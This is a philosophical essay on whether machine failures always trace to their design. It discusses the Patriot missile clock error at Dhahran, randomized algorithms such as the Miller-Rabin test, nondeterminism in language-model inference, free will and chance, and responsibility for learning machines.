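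To find where in the design a mistake occurred, an investigator has to consult documents and people as well as the program, because different mistakes can produce identical programs. If a program adds when it should multiply, the programmer may have typed a plus sign by accident, the plan may have called for addition, or the customer may have asked for a sum when he needed a product. *Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013) classifies errors by such levels of design and implementation, and finds that "malfunction", as philosophers of artefacts typically use the word, covers only one type.

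De Haas and Houkes refuse to trace all such failures to design errors, partly because modern software is so complex. Complexity is a good reason not to expect engineers to find every design error, but the ones they miss are still design errors. Their other reason is stronger. Modern software depends on many people and many other programs to create and run it, so its performance can vary, often for the worse, without a hardware failure or a design error. For example, two sound programs from different firms might interfere with each other when they run on the same computer. This would be a design error only if there were a design that included both programs, and nobody drew one up.

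### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The battery of Patriot missiles defending the air base there did not fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported the Army investigators' conclusion that a computer failure had paralysed the system. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government work for the US Congress, found that the computer was still working but was searching the wrong part of the sky.

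GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains how the system tracked a missile. When the radar detected something that resembled a Scud, the computer used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The system then processed signals only from that area, called the range gate, so it could not track an object outside it. If the object appeared within the range gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud.

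The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary a tenth has no finite form, just as a third has none in decimals. The Patriot's registers, the small stores it used for arithmetic, held only 24 binary digits, so the computer cut the number short. The computer scientist Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. In 100 hours the clock counts 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the total error is:

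3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds

This agrees with GAO's figure. GAO also calculated how far the range gate would move away from the target as the system ran:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances assume a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the shift after 100 hours closer to 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because the system would already have lost the target after about 20 hours.

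Skeel noticed that this cannot be the full explanation. The computer predicts where a missile will be from the time between two radar pulses, not the time since someone switched it on. If both readings are slow by the same proportion, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of the error. He found that the error survived because programmers had changed the software during the war. To cope with fast missiles, they had added a more accurate way of converting the clock's count, but they did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a slow time from an accurate one, and the whole third of a second remained in the result. On Skeel's account, the battery would have been better off if the programmers had left the old conversion alone.

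Even so, every part did what people had built it to do. The clock counted correctly, the registers stored as many digits as they could hold, and the program followed its instructions, including those that had not been improved. In Turing's terms, this was an error of conclusion rather than an error of functioning, because the system calculated the wrong place to look for the Scud.

The operating time mattered as much as the arithmetic. The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and to run for only a few hours in one place before moving. After an hour of running, such an aircraft would travel little more than two metres in the time the clock was off, so the shortened tenth barely mattered for that job. In the Gulf the Army kept Patriots in fixed positions, and by 25 February this battery had been running for more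 than 100 hours. Turning the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock to zero.

The Army had known part of this since 11 February, when its Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. They could have worked it out from the Israeli data, because the system loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50 per cent, which at 20 per cent every eight hours takes 20 hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

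An investigator could therefore name the shortened value for one tenth, the incomplete update, the vague warning or the long operating time as the fault. Changing any one of them might well have kept the Scud inside the range gate, but it would not have guaranteed an interception. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two principal documents did not support the project manager's claim of success against 70 per cent of the Scuds. No part had worn out, although the system became less accurate the longer it ran, and a restart would have restored its accuracy.

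### Does the wide sense of "design" rescue the claim?

If "design" means only the original plan, the claim fits the Dhahran failure poorly. The truncated value of one tenth was the only candidate cause in that plan, and the plan was good enough for the system's original job. The other candidates came from an update, a message and the way the Army used the system.

The wide sense easily covers the update and the message. It can even cover the 100 hours, because the makers could have added an automatic restart or a warning light. Hill takes a similarly broad view of software in *Articulation of Decision Responsibility*, arguing that a program never makes decisions and only carries out decisions that people made elsewhere. She suggests calling an outcome "the result of the programmed assumptions" instead of saying that an algorithm decided it. This is more useful than "computer error" because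 it directs attention to the assumptions, such as the Patriot makers' assumption that nobody would leave the system running for days.

But nobody at the Patriot project decided that the computer should subtract a slow time from an accurate one. Hill can reply that results nobody foresaw still follow from what people wrote. She attributes the decisions to the "programmer (or designer or developer or specification writer or whomever)". If "whomever" can mean any person at any stage, an investigator will always find someone, and her claim will be true whatever happened.

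The rule that an outside cause can harm a system only through an existing vulnerability poses the same danger. Avižienis and colleagues state the rule without exceptions in their basic definitions, but later write that outside faults "usually" need a vulnerability. The later wording is better for testing the claim about design because it allows that some machines fail even though nothing was wrong with them beforehand.

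Floridi and colleagues offer a more exact test of whether a machine's makers had an alternative. They argue that an oven that scorches the kitchen floor is malfunctioning, while a petrol car that pollutes the air is not, because the scorching is avoidable. Other ovens do the same job without it, and choosing one of them takes no extraordinary effort. They add that as clean cars become available at similar cost, people may come to regard pollution as a malfunction too.

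By this standard, a failure traces to the design if the makers could, without extraordinary effort, have provided a comparably useful machine that would not have failed in that way. The investigator should be able to describe that machine. Floridi and colleagues look for such a comparison in an imagined world with only one word processor, which has a bug. They consider comparing it with a possible program that is the same except for the bug, but admit that this makes the explanation vacuous. They prefer to say that another program meeting the same general requirements could exist in principle, which does not seem much more demanding. At Dhahran, the Army had already released the better software, so the comparison is with a real program. That failure traces to the design if we use the word in the wide sense, which includes updates and instructions to users.

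Other failures do not pass this test. If a clock's spring snaps after forty years of daily use, a stronger spring might have lasted fifty, but no maker can supply one that lasts forever. If a stranger repairs the clock badly, the fault belongs to the design only if the stranger counts as one of its makers. A cosmic ray may corrupt a number in the clock's memory, and protecting a cheap clock against this could cost more than the clock. But we could reasonably expect an aircraft's makers to guard against the same event, so in an aircraft it might count as a design failure. Some misuse doesn't test the claim. Floridi and colleagues point out that a telephone that makes a poor doorstop is not malfunctioning, because holding doors was never its function.

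Turing described a machine that could be wrong even if its makers had done everything well. It would draw general conclusions from past cases, and he thought people should expect such a method to give false results occasionally. Suppose a machine has recorded a bus arriving at ten past eight every weekday for a year. It predicts the same time for tomorrow, but the driver falls ill and the bus never comes. A machine that made no predictions would have avoided the mistake, but it would have been no use to anyone waiting for a bus. The machine was wrong that morning because the driver was ill, but it could make such a mistake because it was designed to predict from past cases.

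## Does randomness in the design move the fault elsewhere?

A sick bus driver is a chance event outside the machine. Makers also put chance inside machines on purpose, which seems to weaken the link between a failure and the design. Suppose an alarm clock picks one of twenty tunes at random each morning so that its owner doesn't get used to any of them. On the morning of her job interview it plays a lullaby, and she sleeps through the alarm. The makers can truthfully say that they did not choose the lullaby for that morning, so it is hard to see how the failure came from their design.

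The makers still chose to use chance, and they chose its range and odds. They put the lullaby on the list and gave it one chance in twenty, so it would play about eighteen times a year. The draw determined only which mornings she would oversleep. The makers could have left the lullaby out, made it rarer or added a buzzer that started five minutes later.

The reply is easy to accept here because a lullaby is a poor alarm on any morning. A harder test would be a case where the makers had a good reason to use chance and carefully limited the risk.

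### A test for prime numbers

A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Some systems for signing documents electronically need very large primes, and checking whether a number that large is prime by trying divisors one by one would take far too long. Gary Miller devised a faster test that involved no chance, but its results were certain only if the extended Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture, was true. In *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, Rabin (1980) removed the need for the conjecture by introducing random choices. The resulting test, now called the Miller-Rabin test, is sometimes wrong, but its users can limit the probability of error.

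To test a number n, the computer picks a smaller number b at random, raises it to the power n − 1 and finds the remainder after dividing by n. If n is prime, the remainder must be 1. Any other remainder proves that n is composite, and Rabin then calls b a "witness". For example, 2²⁴ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 25, so 2 is a witness that 25 is composite. But 7²⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, so picking 7 would not show whether 25 is prime or composite.

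A few composites, such as 561, leave a remainder of 1 for every b that shares no factor with them. The test therefore also examines some smaller powers of b, which can expose a factor of n. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67. One less than that is 66, which shares the factor 33 with 561, so 2 is a witness that 561 is composite.

Rabin proved that for every composite number above 4, at least three quarters of the possible choices of b are witnesses. A composite therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/4. If the computer picks b afresh each time, the composite passes k rounds with probability at most

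(1/4) × (1/4) × … × (1/4) = 4⁻ᵏ

For k = 20 this is about 9 in 10 trillion. Rabin says that the user chooses k according to "the desired reliability":

| Rounds (k) | Highest probability that a composite passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 |
| 10 | about 1 in a million |
| 20 | about 1 in a trillion |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion billion |

These are upper limits, and most composites are much easier to detect. In Rabin's runs, the first or second choice of b always showed that a composite number was composite. But the limit of 1/4 is close to the true figure for some numbers, such as 652,969,351, for which only 75.13 per cent of the choices are witnesses.

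The people who build the test into a program also know which of its results can be wrong. A result of "composite" is correct unless the computer itself has malfunctioned, so only a result of "prime" can be wrong. In other programs, chance can't affect the answer at all. Beame's *Randomized Algorithms* gives the example of Quicksort, a sorting method whose random choices make it fast and simple without affecting whether the result is correct. A designer can therefore decide how much chance can affect a program's answer.

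Rabin's guarantee holds for each number separately, not just on average over easy and hard ones. If the test classifies a composite number as prime, nobody can blame the user for entering an unsuitable number, because the makers accepted the same maximum risk for every number.

Rabin also warns that the probability of error describes the procedure, not the number being tested. With fifty rounds, the procedure makes on average no more than one mistake in 2¹⁰⁰ uses. A number that passes is not "prime with probability" almost 1, because it either is prime or isn't. The makers chose the procedure, but they had no say in whether a given number is prime.

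### How small risks add up

A risk that looks negligible for one user can make a failure likely for the makers. Suppose a machine fails once in a million uses, roughly the upper limit for ten rounds of the test, and people use it a million times. If the uses are independent, the probability that it never fails is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a machine has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing on each use, the probability of at least one failure is about 63 per cent after a million uses and about 95 per cent after three million. A maker with millions of customers should therefore expect a failure, even though any one user is unlikely to see one.

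Failures of a randomized design can be traced to the design partly because its makers can predict fairly well how many there will be, even though they can't predict who will suffer them or when. If they find the number too high, they can change the design. In a randomized primality test, for example, going from ten rounds to twenty roughly doubles the work of confirming a prime and brings the probability of even one error in a million tests below one in a million.

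The calculation depends on the uses being independent. If every copy of a program makes the same "random" choices in the same order, one unlucky choice can affect them all at once. There may be no failures for years and then thousands in one day. The makers therefore have to consider both how likely each failure is and where the random numbers come from.

### Where the variation comes from

Turing described a computer "with a random element", which could follow an instruction to throw a die and store the result. He noted that people sometimes say such a machine has free will, though he would not use the phrase himself. He added that an observer can't normally tell whether a machine contains a random element, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of π would behave similarly.

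A fixed calculation produces the digits of π, even though they look random. Many programs get their "random" numbers similarly, from a calculation that starts with a number called a seed. These numbers are called pseudo-random because the same seed always produces the same sequence. *Prime Numbers*, a web page on primality testing, asks in what sense the errors of the Miller-Rabin test are probabilistic, and notes that generators based on physical processes also exist.

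If the alarm clock uses a pseudo-random sequence, the objection about chance is weak. Its makers supplied the calculation and arranged how the clock would get its seed, which together determined that it would play the lullaby on the day of the interview. The makers didn't know this, but programmers often don't know what a calculation will produce, and that doesn't make the result a matter of chance.

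Replacing random choices with fixed ones can also make a machine worse. *Primality Testing Revisited* discusses experience with Rabin's test in the computer algebra program Axiom. It cites a 29-digit composite that the test reports as "probably prime" for every value of b in a certain set. A program that always drew its values from that set would get this number wrong however often the user repeated the test. If b were chosen at random from the whole range, the number would pass twenty rounds at most about once in a trillion attempts.

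Physical noise, such as disturbance from heat or radiation, is another source of variation. Makers can use it to generate random numbers, but it can also corrupt a calculation. Rabin thought one expected error in a billion billion tests was small compared with the errors computers made in practice. Beame likewise says an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is as good as zero in practice because a hardware fault is more likely. Beyond a certain number of rounds, makers who want fewer wrong answers should improve the hardware rather than add more rounds.

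A machine can also surprise its makers because of what it has learned, even if nothing random happens when people use it. Some variation is neither designed nor wanted, and this is harder to reconcile with the claim that the makers chose the odds.

### A language model at temperature zero

A language model produces text one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the program usually draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

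Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, tested this with a large model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers gave it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

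The differences began with rounding, which also played a part in the Patriot failure. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding the sum removes the 0.1. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

This explains how the order could matter, but not why it changed between identical requests. Thinking Machines Lab rejects, in this case, the common explanation that graphics chips do many calculations in parallel and the order depends on which finishes first. When the lab repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the results agreed exactly.

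They found that the cause was the number of other requests on the server. A server saves time by processing several people's requests in one batch, and the software divides up the additions differently depending on the batch's size. Other people's questions therefore slightly changed the rounding in the calculation about Feynman. Where two tokens were almost equally probable, this was enough to change which one ranked higher, and the rest of the answer then followed from a different word.

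The researchers rewrote the operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the usual software took 26 seconds and the rewritten version took 42, about 62 per cent longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the average slowdown to about 34 per cent later that month. Its software also lets users fix the seed for each request, so they can repeat an answer even when the temperature is above zero.

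Like batch size, hardware, software and numerical precision can also change a model's outputs. Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured this divergence in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They also developed a method that stores a model's numbers in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which reduces the divergence and uses less memory than full 32-bit storage.

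The different birthplaces were not a failure, since Queens is part of New York City. But the same mechanism could determine whether the machine gives a right or a wrong answer when the two are nearly tied. The standard reply would then be false as it stands, because nobody chose this variation or set its odds; it was a side effect of the fast software the makers chose.

Such a failure can still be traced to the design if the makers had a reasonable alternative. That alternative would have been hard to describe before anyone had worked out the cause and a remedy. Now a firm that runs a model can remove this source of variation if it accepts slower answers, so leaving it in is a choice. Whether it is reasonable to expect the firm to accept the slowdown depends on what the model is for. It might be too much to expect for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but reasonable for a program that helps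 doctors check doses.

The experiment also suggests that "chance" depends partly on what the observer can see. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests. Someone who could see all the traffic could in principle predict the result, but the person asking about Feynman can't, because they don't see the other requests.

### Aristotle on chance

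Aristotle's account of chance in the *Physics* fits this meeting of unrelated requests rather well. A man collecting money for a feast goes to the market for some other reason and happens to meet someone he wanted to collect from. He would have gone there to find this person if he had known they would be there, but he didn't know, so he gets the money by chance. He could have gone to the market for any number of reasons, such as to see a show or avoid somebody.

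Aristotle calls chance an incidental cause. A housebuilder causes a house because he is a housebuilder. If he also plays the flute, one can say that a flute-player caused the house, but his flute-playing does not explain the house. In the same way, the man's errand led to the money only incidentally. Chance of this kind presupposes purpose, because the meeting would not be lucky if the man had no errand and no wish to collect the money.

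Aristotle treats luck (*tuchē*) as one kind of thing that happens of itself, and says that only beings capable of deliberate action can have it. A stone that hits a man did not fall in order to hit him, and it can't have bad luck. By this standard, only the owner was unlucky when the alarm clock played the lullaby.

He concludes that chance comes after intelligence and nature in the order of causes, because nothing incidental can come before a cause in its own right. This supports the reply about designed chance. The clock's random draw happens because its makers wanted variety, so it is not a separate source of action that competes with them. Its result counts as a failure only because somebody wanted to wake up.

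But in Aristotle's example, the man's errand explains only why he was in the market, not why the other person was there too. Likewise, the makers' decisions explain why the clock draws tunes and why it will sometimes draw the lullaby, but not why it drew the lullaby on that particular morning. We can therefore trace a failure to the design if that means explaining why the machine could fail in this way and how often it would, but not if it means explaining exactly when it failed.

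### Why chance gives a machine no control

Even if the makers did not control the draw, the long dispute about human free will gives reasons to doubt that the machine did. Libertarians (the term here is unrelated to politics) believe that people have free will and that they would not have it if earlier events fixed everything they did, so their view requires some human choices to be undetermined. Peter van Inwagen believes in free will too, but thinks it a mystery how anyone could control an undetermined choice.

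Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* (2012) quotes a passage in which van Inwagen imagines that Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and that nothing determines which she will do. God then resets the universe about a thousand times to exactly the state it was in before her choice. Alice tells the truth in 493 of the replays and lies in 508. Van Inwagen thinks that anyone who watched this would become convinced that the next result was a matter of chance. Alice made her original choice in exactly the same circumstances, so it would seem to be a matter of chance too.

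Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, compares undetermined choices with the results of an imaginary machine, the Randomizer, which uses quantum events to light a red or a white lamp with equal probability. When Clara turns the machine's key, it may be up to her whether a lamp lights, but it isn't up to anyone which one does. Shabo then supposes that scientists have hidden a smaller device in Clara's brain that sometimes makes her decision random in the same way. He asks what makes an ordinary undetermined decision any more up to her than a randomised one, if nothing before the ordinary decision differs according to which way it goes.

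Several philosophers dispute the argument as it applies to people. According to Shabo, Laura Ekstrom objects that "chance" can mean either that an event was not certain beforehand or that it had no purpose. Alice's lie may have been uncertain and still have had a purpose. Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, denies that a steady proportion of results would show a lack of control. This seems right in some cases. If Alice told the truth in 990 out of a thousand replays, her honesty might explain it.

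These replies hardly apply to the alarm clock, because its random draw serves no purpose of its own and the steady proportion of lullabies comes from the list its makers supplied. The clock is in effect a Randomizer with twenty lamps. When a machine includes a random draw, its makers no longer control the exact result, but the machine does not control it either.

Robert Kane's libertarian defence of free will comes closest to suggesting how chance and responsibility could go together. In *Libertarianism* (2009), Kane argues that people have free will only if they ultimately originate at least some of their own ends. He says they do this in "self-forming actions", when they are torn between two options.

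Suppose a woman must decide whether to take a job abroad or stay near her ailing father. Information Philosopher's *Robert Kane’s Libertarianism* describes Kane's view that such a person has good reasons for either choice and can take responsibility for whichever she makes. Information Philosopher's *Standard Argument* adds that Kane credits the effort she puts into the decision. Chance may stop one effort from succeeding, but she was still trying to make the choice that results. Critics still object that the final step is luck. Moore's *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection* raises this objection against Kane and others, though Moore finds one reading of Kane promising.

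A machine could imitate part of this. Suppose a delivery robot's program gives the same score to a short route past a school and a longer one past empty fields, so the robot picks one at random. There is a reason for taking either route. But the robot does not struggle with the decision, and its makers, not the robot, wanted fast deliveries and safe children. On Kane's view, the woman is responsible because she cares about both outcomes and tries to bring each about. The robot does neither, even though its program includes a random draw.

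Suppose a robot picks a goal at random from a long list each morning, and on Tuesday it sets out to count pigeons instead of delivering parcels. Its makers did not pick that goal for Tuesday, but they supplied the list, and the draw gave the robot its goal much as the device in Clara's brain gave her a decision. If setting an end required only a source other than the makers, the robot would have set its own end, which the argument says no machine can do. The argument is therefore more plausible if setting an end also requires some grasp of why it is worth pursuing. A machine with that grasp would be a serious candidate for agency, whether or not it contained any random element.

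### When nothing was wrong with the design

The reply that the makers chose the odds is convincing when they chose badly, as with the lullaby. If they chose well, the failure is still connected to their decision, but the design may have no defect.

Suppose two sensors in a greenhouse report to a receiver over the same radio channel. If both transmit at once, neither message gets through, and each has to try again. If they always waited the same time before retrying, they would clash forever. Their makers therefore have each sensor pick one of sixteen short delays at random. The two pick the same delay with probability 1/16, and they do so five times in a row with probability

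(1/16)⁵ ≈ 1 in a million

One night, repeated clashes between two sensors' messages delay a frost warning until it is too late, and the tomatoes die. Both sensors worked properly and the program was correct. A wider range of random delays would have made repeated clashes rarer but also slowed many ordinary messages. If the makers weighed this trade-off sensibly, it is hard to name anything they should have done differently.

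It is more sensible to call the late warning a failure without a fault than to call the random delay itself the fault. The delay helped cause the failure, but if that made it a fault, every such sensor would be faulty from the day it left the factory, including the best one anybody could make. The failure still traces to the design in the wide sense, because the makers decided to accept a small risk of delay. Whether anyone deserves blame for accepting it is a separate matter.

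Accepting the same odds might be a poor choice in other circumstances. A maker who sells ten million sensors, or who uses the same radio system in smoke alarms, has reason to pay for a second channel. A risk can also become unreasonable after release if customers start to use the machine more often or for something more dangerous.

An investigator should be slow to blame bad luck, because a defect can look just like it. If a thirty-round prime test ever reported a composite number as prime, a hardware error or a broken random number generator would be a far more likely cause than thirty unlucky choices. In the greenhouse, the investigator can check how often the sensors clash. The makers intended a clash on about one retry in sixteen. If the sensors clash on every retry, both may be generating pseudo-random delays from the same seed, which would be an ordinary design fault.

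## Does the claim hold for machines that learn?

The makers of the greenhouse sensors chose the sixteen possible delays themselves, so they could calculate how often two sensors would clash. When a machine learns, a procedure sets the numbers that govern its behaviour, and its makers may not understand those numbers even on inspection. Learning is a harder case than chance for the claim that failures trace to design, because the makers may know neither the possible outcomes nor the odds.

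In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Turing quotes her remark that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. He later discusses a stronger version, that a machine can *only* do what people know how to order it to do, which is very close to the slogan behind the claim about design.

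Turing first says that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly or in a hurry. He thinks philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that returned one sixteen-figure number when given another, and he defied anyone to predict its outputs from earlier ones. But he had written the program himself, so the example shows that people can fail to foresee what a design will do, which a defender of the claim can easily accept.

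Turing's discussion of learning is a more serious challenge. He suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing a more complicated one to imitate an adult's. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". A reward signal would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment signal would make it less likely to. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, though he thought his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. Given that ignorance, he found the stronger version of Lovelace's remark strange.

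Turing also asked how a machine could learn if its rules, which describe how it will react whatever happens to it, can't change. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, which are valid for a time. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, which can stay the same while people change the laws under it. People wrote the lasting rules of a learning machine, but its behaviour on a given day also depends on the temporary ones, which perhaps nobody has read.

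### How training sets the numbers

A small example shows where the temporary rules come from. Suppose a firm makes an oven that predicts how long a potato needs to bake. Its program multiplies the potato's weight, in hundreds of grams, by a number w. This number starts at zero, and a training program, rather than anyone at the firm, adjusts it using records of potatoes already baked.

The makers give the training program an objective, which is to make the square of the error as small as possible. After each prediction, the program changes w by a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error:

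new w = w − 0.05 × 2 × weight × (predicted time − actual time)

Suppose the only record is a 200-gram potato that took 50 minutes. With w at zero, the program predicts 0 minutes, so the new w is 0 − 0.05 × 2 × 2 × (0 − 50) = 10. Repeating the calculation brings w closer and closer to 25:

| Rounds of training | w | Predicted time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 |
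| 3 | 19.6 | 39.2 |
| 10 | 24.8 | 49.7 |

Nobody wrote the number 25, but it is easy to see how the makers' choices led to it and how those choices could also lead to bad potatoes. If the firm recorded its times in an unusually hot oven, the data are at fault. The objective treats a raw potato and an overcooked one as equally bad, which most cooks would not. If the makers stop after three rounds, the potatoes come out hard. If they replace 0.05 with 0.3, w jumps to 60, then to −24, and the swings keep growing. They also chose to use weight alone, so the program can't allow for a long thin potato baking faster than a round one.

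The same kinds of choice go into a large language model, but its training adjusts billions of numbers, and few if any of them have a meaning as plain as "minutes per hundred grams". According to an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, people generally can't trace what such a system does to specific choices by its designer or experiences the system had. The article predicts that the origins of some behaviours will always be at least as hard to know as those of other people's behaviour.

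This weakens the claim about design less than it may seem to, because a failure can come from the training data as a whole even if no single record explains it. A cook can tell that a soup has too much salt without knowing which pinch spoiled it. Still, an investigator who wants to prevent the next failure has to know whether to change the data, the objective or something else, and that is rarely obvious from looking at the model's billions of numbers.

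### The user's view and the designer's view

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, asked whether a program that changes itself could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for what it did. They pictured the program as working from a table that specifies what to do next in each situation. They separated the user's view of the program from the designer's, and compared cases where the program can't modify the table, can modify it, and can modify it completely.

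Suppose a heating controller learns when a family comes home. Over a month, a user sees it switch on at six, then at half past five, and may feel that it has developed habits. Its designer sees a table of switching times and a routine that moves each one towards the time when someone last opened the front door. Without seeing the table and the routine, the user would find it hard to tell this controller from one programmed in advance with every change of time.

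Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that an agent with an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They say the designer keeps "strong moral responsibility" even for an agent with a fully modifiable table that can learn and form intentions, in their special senses of those words. They were arguing against Floridi and Sanders, who had set less demanding conditions for moral agency.

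Their second conclusion allows people other than the designer to be responsible too. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) quotes a passage from the same researchers' earlier paper, in which they include people who buy artificial agents, train neural networks or put an agent to use among those who share a duty to avoid harm. In their view, not knowing how the agent will eventually behave does not release anyone from that duty. If the heating controller's owner trains it badly, she is also part of the explanation for its failure.

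### Hew's test

In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, Hew (2014) proposes that a machine cannot be a moral agent if outside humans supplied all of its rules and all of the mechanisms that supply those rules. To test this, one identifies what supplied the machine's rules, then what supplied the rules of those suppliers, and so on. If every such chain reaches outside humans after a finite number of steps, the machine is not a moral agent.

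In the case of a mousetrap, the chain ends at once with the people who designed, built and set it. The heating controller takes one more step. Its switching times come from the learning routine, and the learning routine comes from a programmer. Hew applies the test to several technologies that might seem to escape it, and each time finds a part that people supplied and that stays as they made it:

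| Technology | What changes | What stays as people wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modifying code | Parts of the program | The part that makes the modifications |
| Machine learning | The way inputs lead to outputs | The program that learns from experience |
| Meta-adaptive systems | The way the system adapts | The logic that governs those changes |
| Evolutionary computing | A population of possible solutions | The methods of growth and selection |

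Hew names Grodzinsky and colleagues as his closest precedent and agrees with their position. He adds that if a machine can modify its own table, one can think of it as two machines, the first with a table that changes and the second making those changes according to a fixed table. Neither is a moral agent by his test.

A machine could escape the claim if at least one of its chains never reached an outside human. Hew suggests that the most promising way to do this may be a loop, in which one system rewrites the system that supplies its own rules until nothing attributable to a person remains. He thinks neural networks might make this possible, because the state of one unit could set the rules for others, but a network does not qualify if its states and connections come from training by humans. Hew said that such a loop was beyond the technology foreseeable in 2014, though he did not claim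 it was impossible. That judgement needs checking against current technology, and his test makes it fairly clear what to look for. For example, if a model writes the training program for its successor, the chain is longer but still leads back to the people who trained the first model.

Reviewers asked Hew whether a person's responsibility might fade if they built a machine that built a second machine, and so on for thousands of generations. He replies with an example in which the last machine builds an ordinary mousetrap. If responsibility faded with each generation, the person who started the line would eventually have no responsibility for the trap, even though it was identical to one made by hand.

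That reply works less well when nobody can predict the final product, so Hew adds another example. Someone switches on a closed machine without knowing what it will build. It seems reasonable to hold her responsible for what comes out. She then learns that a long line of machines was at work inside. It would be odd if this discovery reduced her responsibility, since she took the same gamble either way. Hew admits that such a result would be unsatisfactory rather than contradictory.

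His examples support tracing the origin of a machine's behaviour through any number of steps. They may not settle how much moral responsibility the people at the end of the chain have. Hew assigns all of it to them by a separate rule, regardless of what they knew.

The test also depends on what counts as supplying a rule. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, describe an experiment in which Google trained robotic arms to open a door. The controlling program added small random changes to each movement and recorded the movements that worked best. People wrote the program, but which movements worked depended on the door. If the door helped to supply the arm's rules, some of those rules trace back to an object that perhaps nobody made with robots in mind. Hew could reply that the door provided only evidence, which the program turned into rules. This seems right, but it again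 raises the problem of inputs, because the same program would have produced different rules with a different door.

Hew's reviewers also asked about an adult human in her right mind. He answers that she is one of the suppliers of her own rules, so responsibility for her actions never has to be traced to someone else. This gives the result he wants, but he assumes that she supplies her own rules and does not show how.

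### What "autonomous" means

Johnson and Verdicchio think that people misunderstand learning machines partly because of the word "autonomous". When applied to a person, the word suggests the freedom to decide how to act. They propose a more modest meaning for machines, in which a machine is autonomous to the extent that its course of action is settled while it runs, in response to its surroundings and without human intervention.

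A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers and one that buys shares in the best company available both run without help. The programmer settled every step of the first program in advance, but the second program's purchases depend on market data. If two companies tie for first place, one version of the share-buying program asks its user to choose, and another breaks the tie itself, perhaps by taking the older company or picking one at random. The version that asks is less autonomous, but both follow criteria that somebody wrote.

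On this account, autonomy makes a machine harder to predict because people stop watching it. Suppose a robot waters every garden in a neighbourhood according to how dry the soil is. Its owner doesn't know where it is this afternoon because she hasn't measured the soil in the other gardens. Her uncertainty is about the robot's inputs, so it isn't evidence that the robot has a will of its own.

Johnson and Verdicchio add that a machine's program and physical parts limit what it can do, even if it learns. A Roomba, a robot that vacuums floors, may take an unexpected path across the carpet, but it won't climb the wall. They imagine a later model with a camera that learns to avoid toy bricks after its owner complains. That model would still learn within boundaries that its makers set. They call it "sociotechnical blindness" to discuss machines without mentioning the humans involved.

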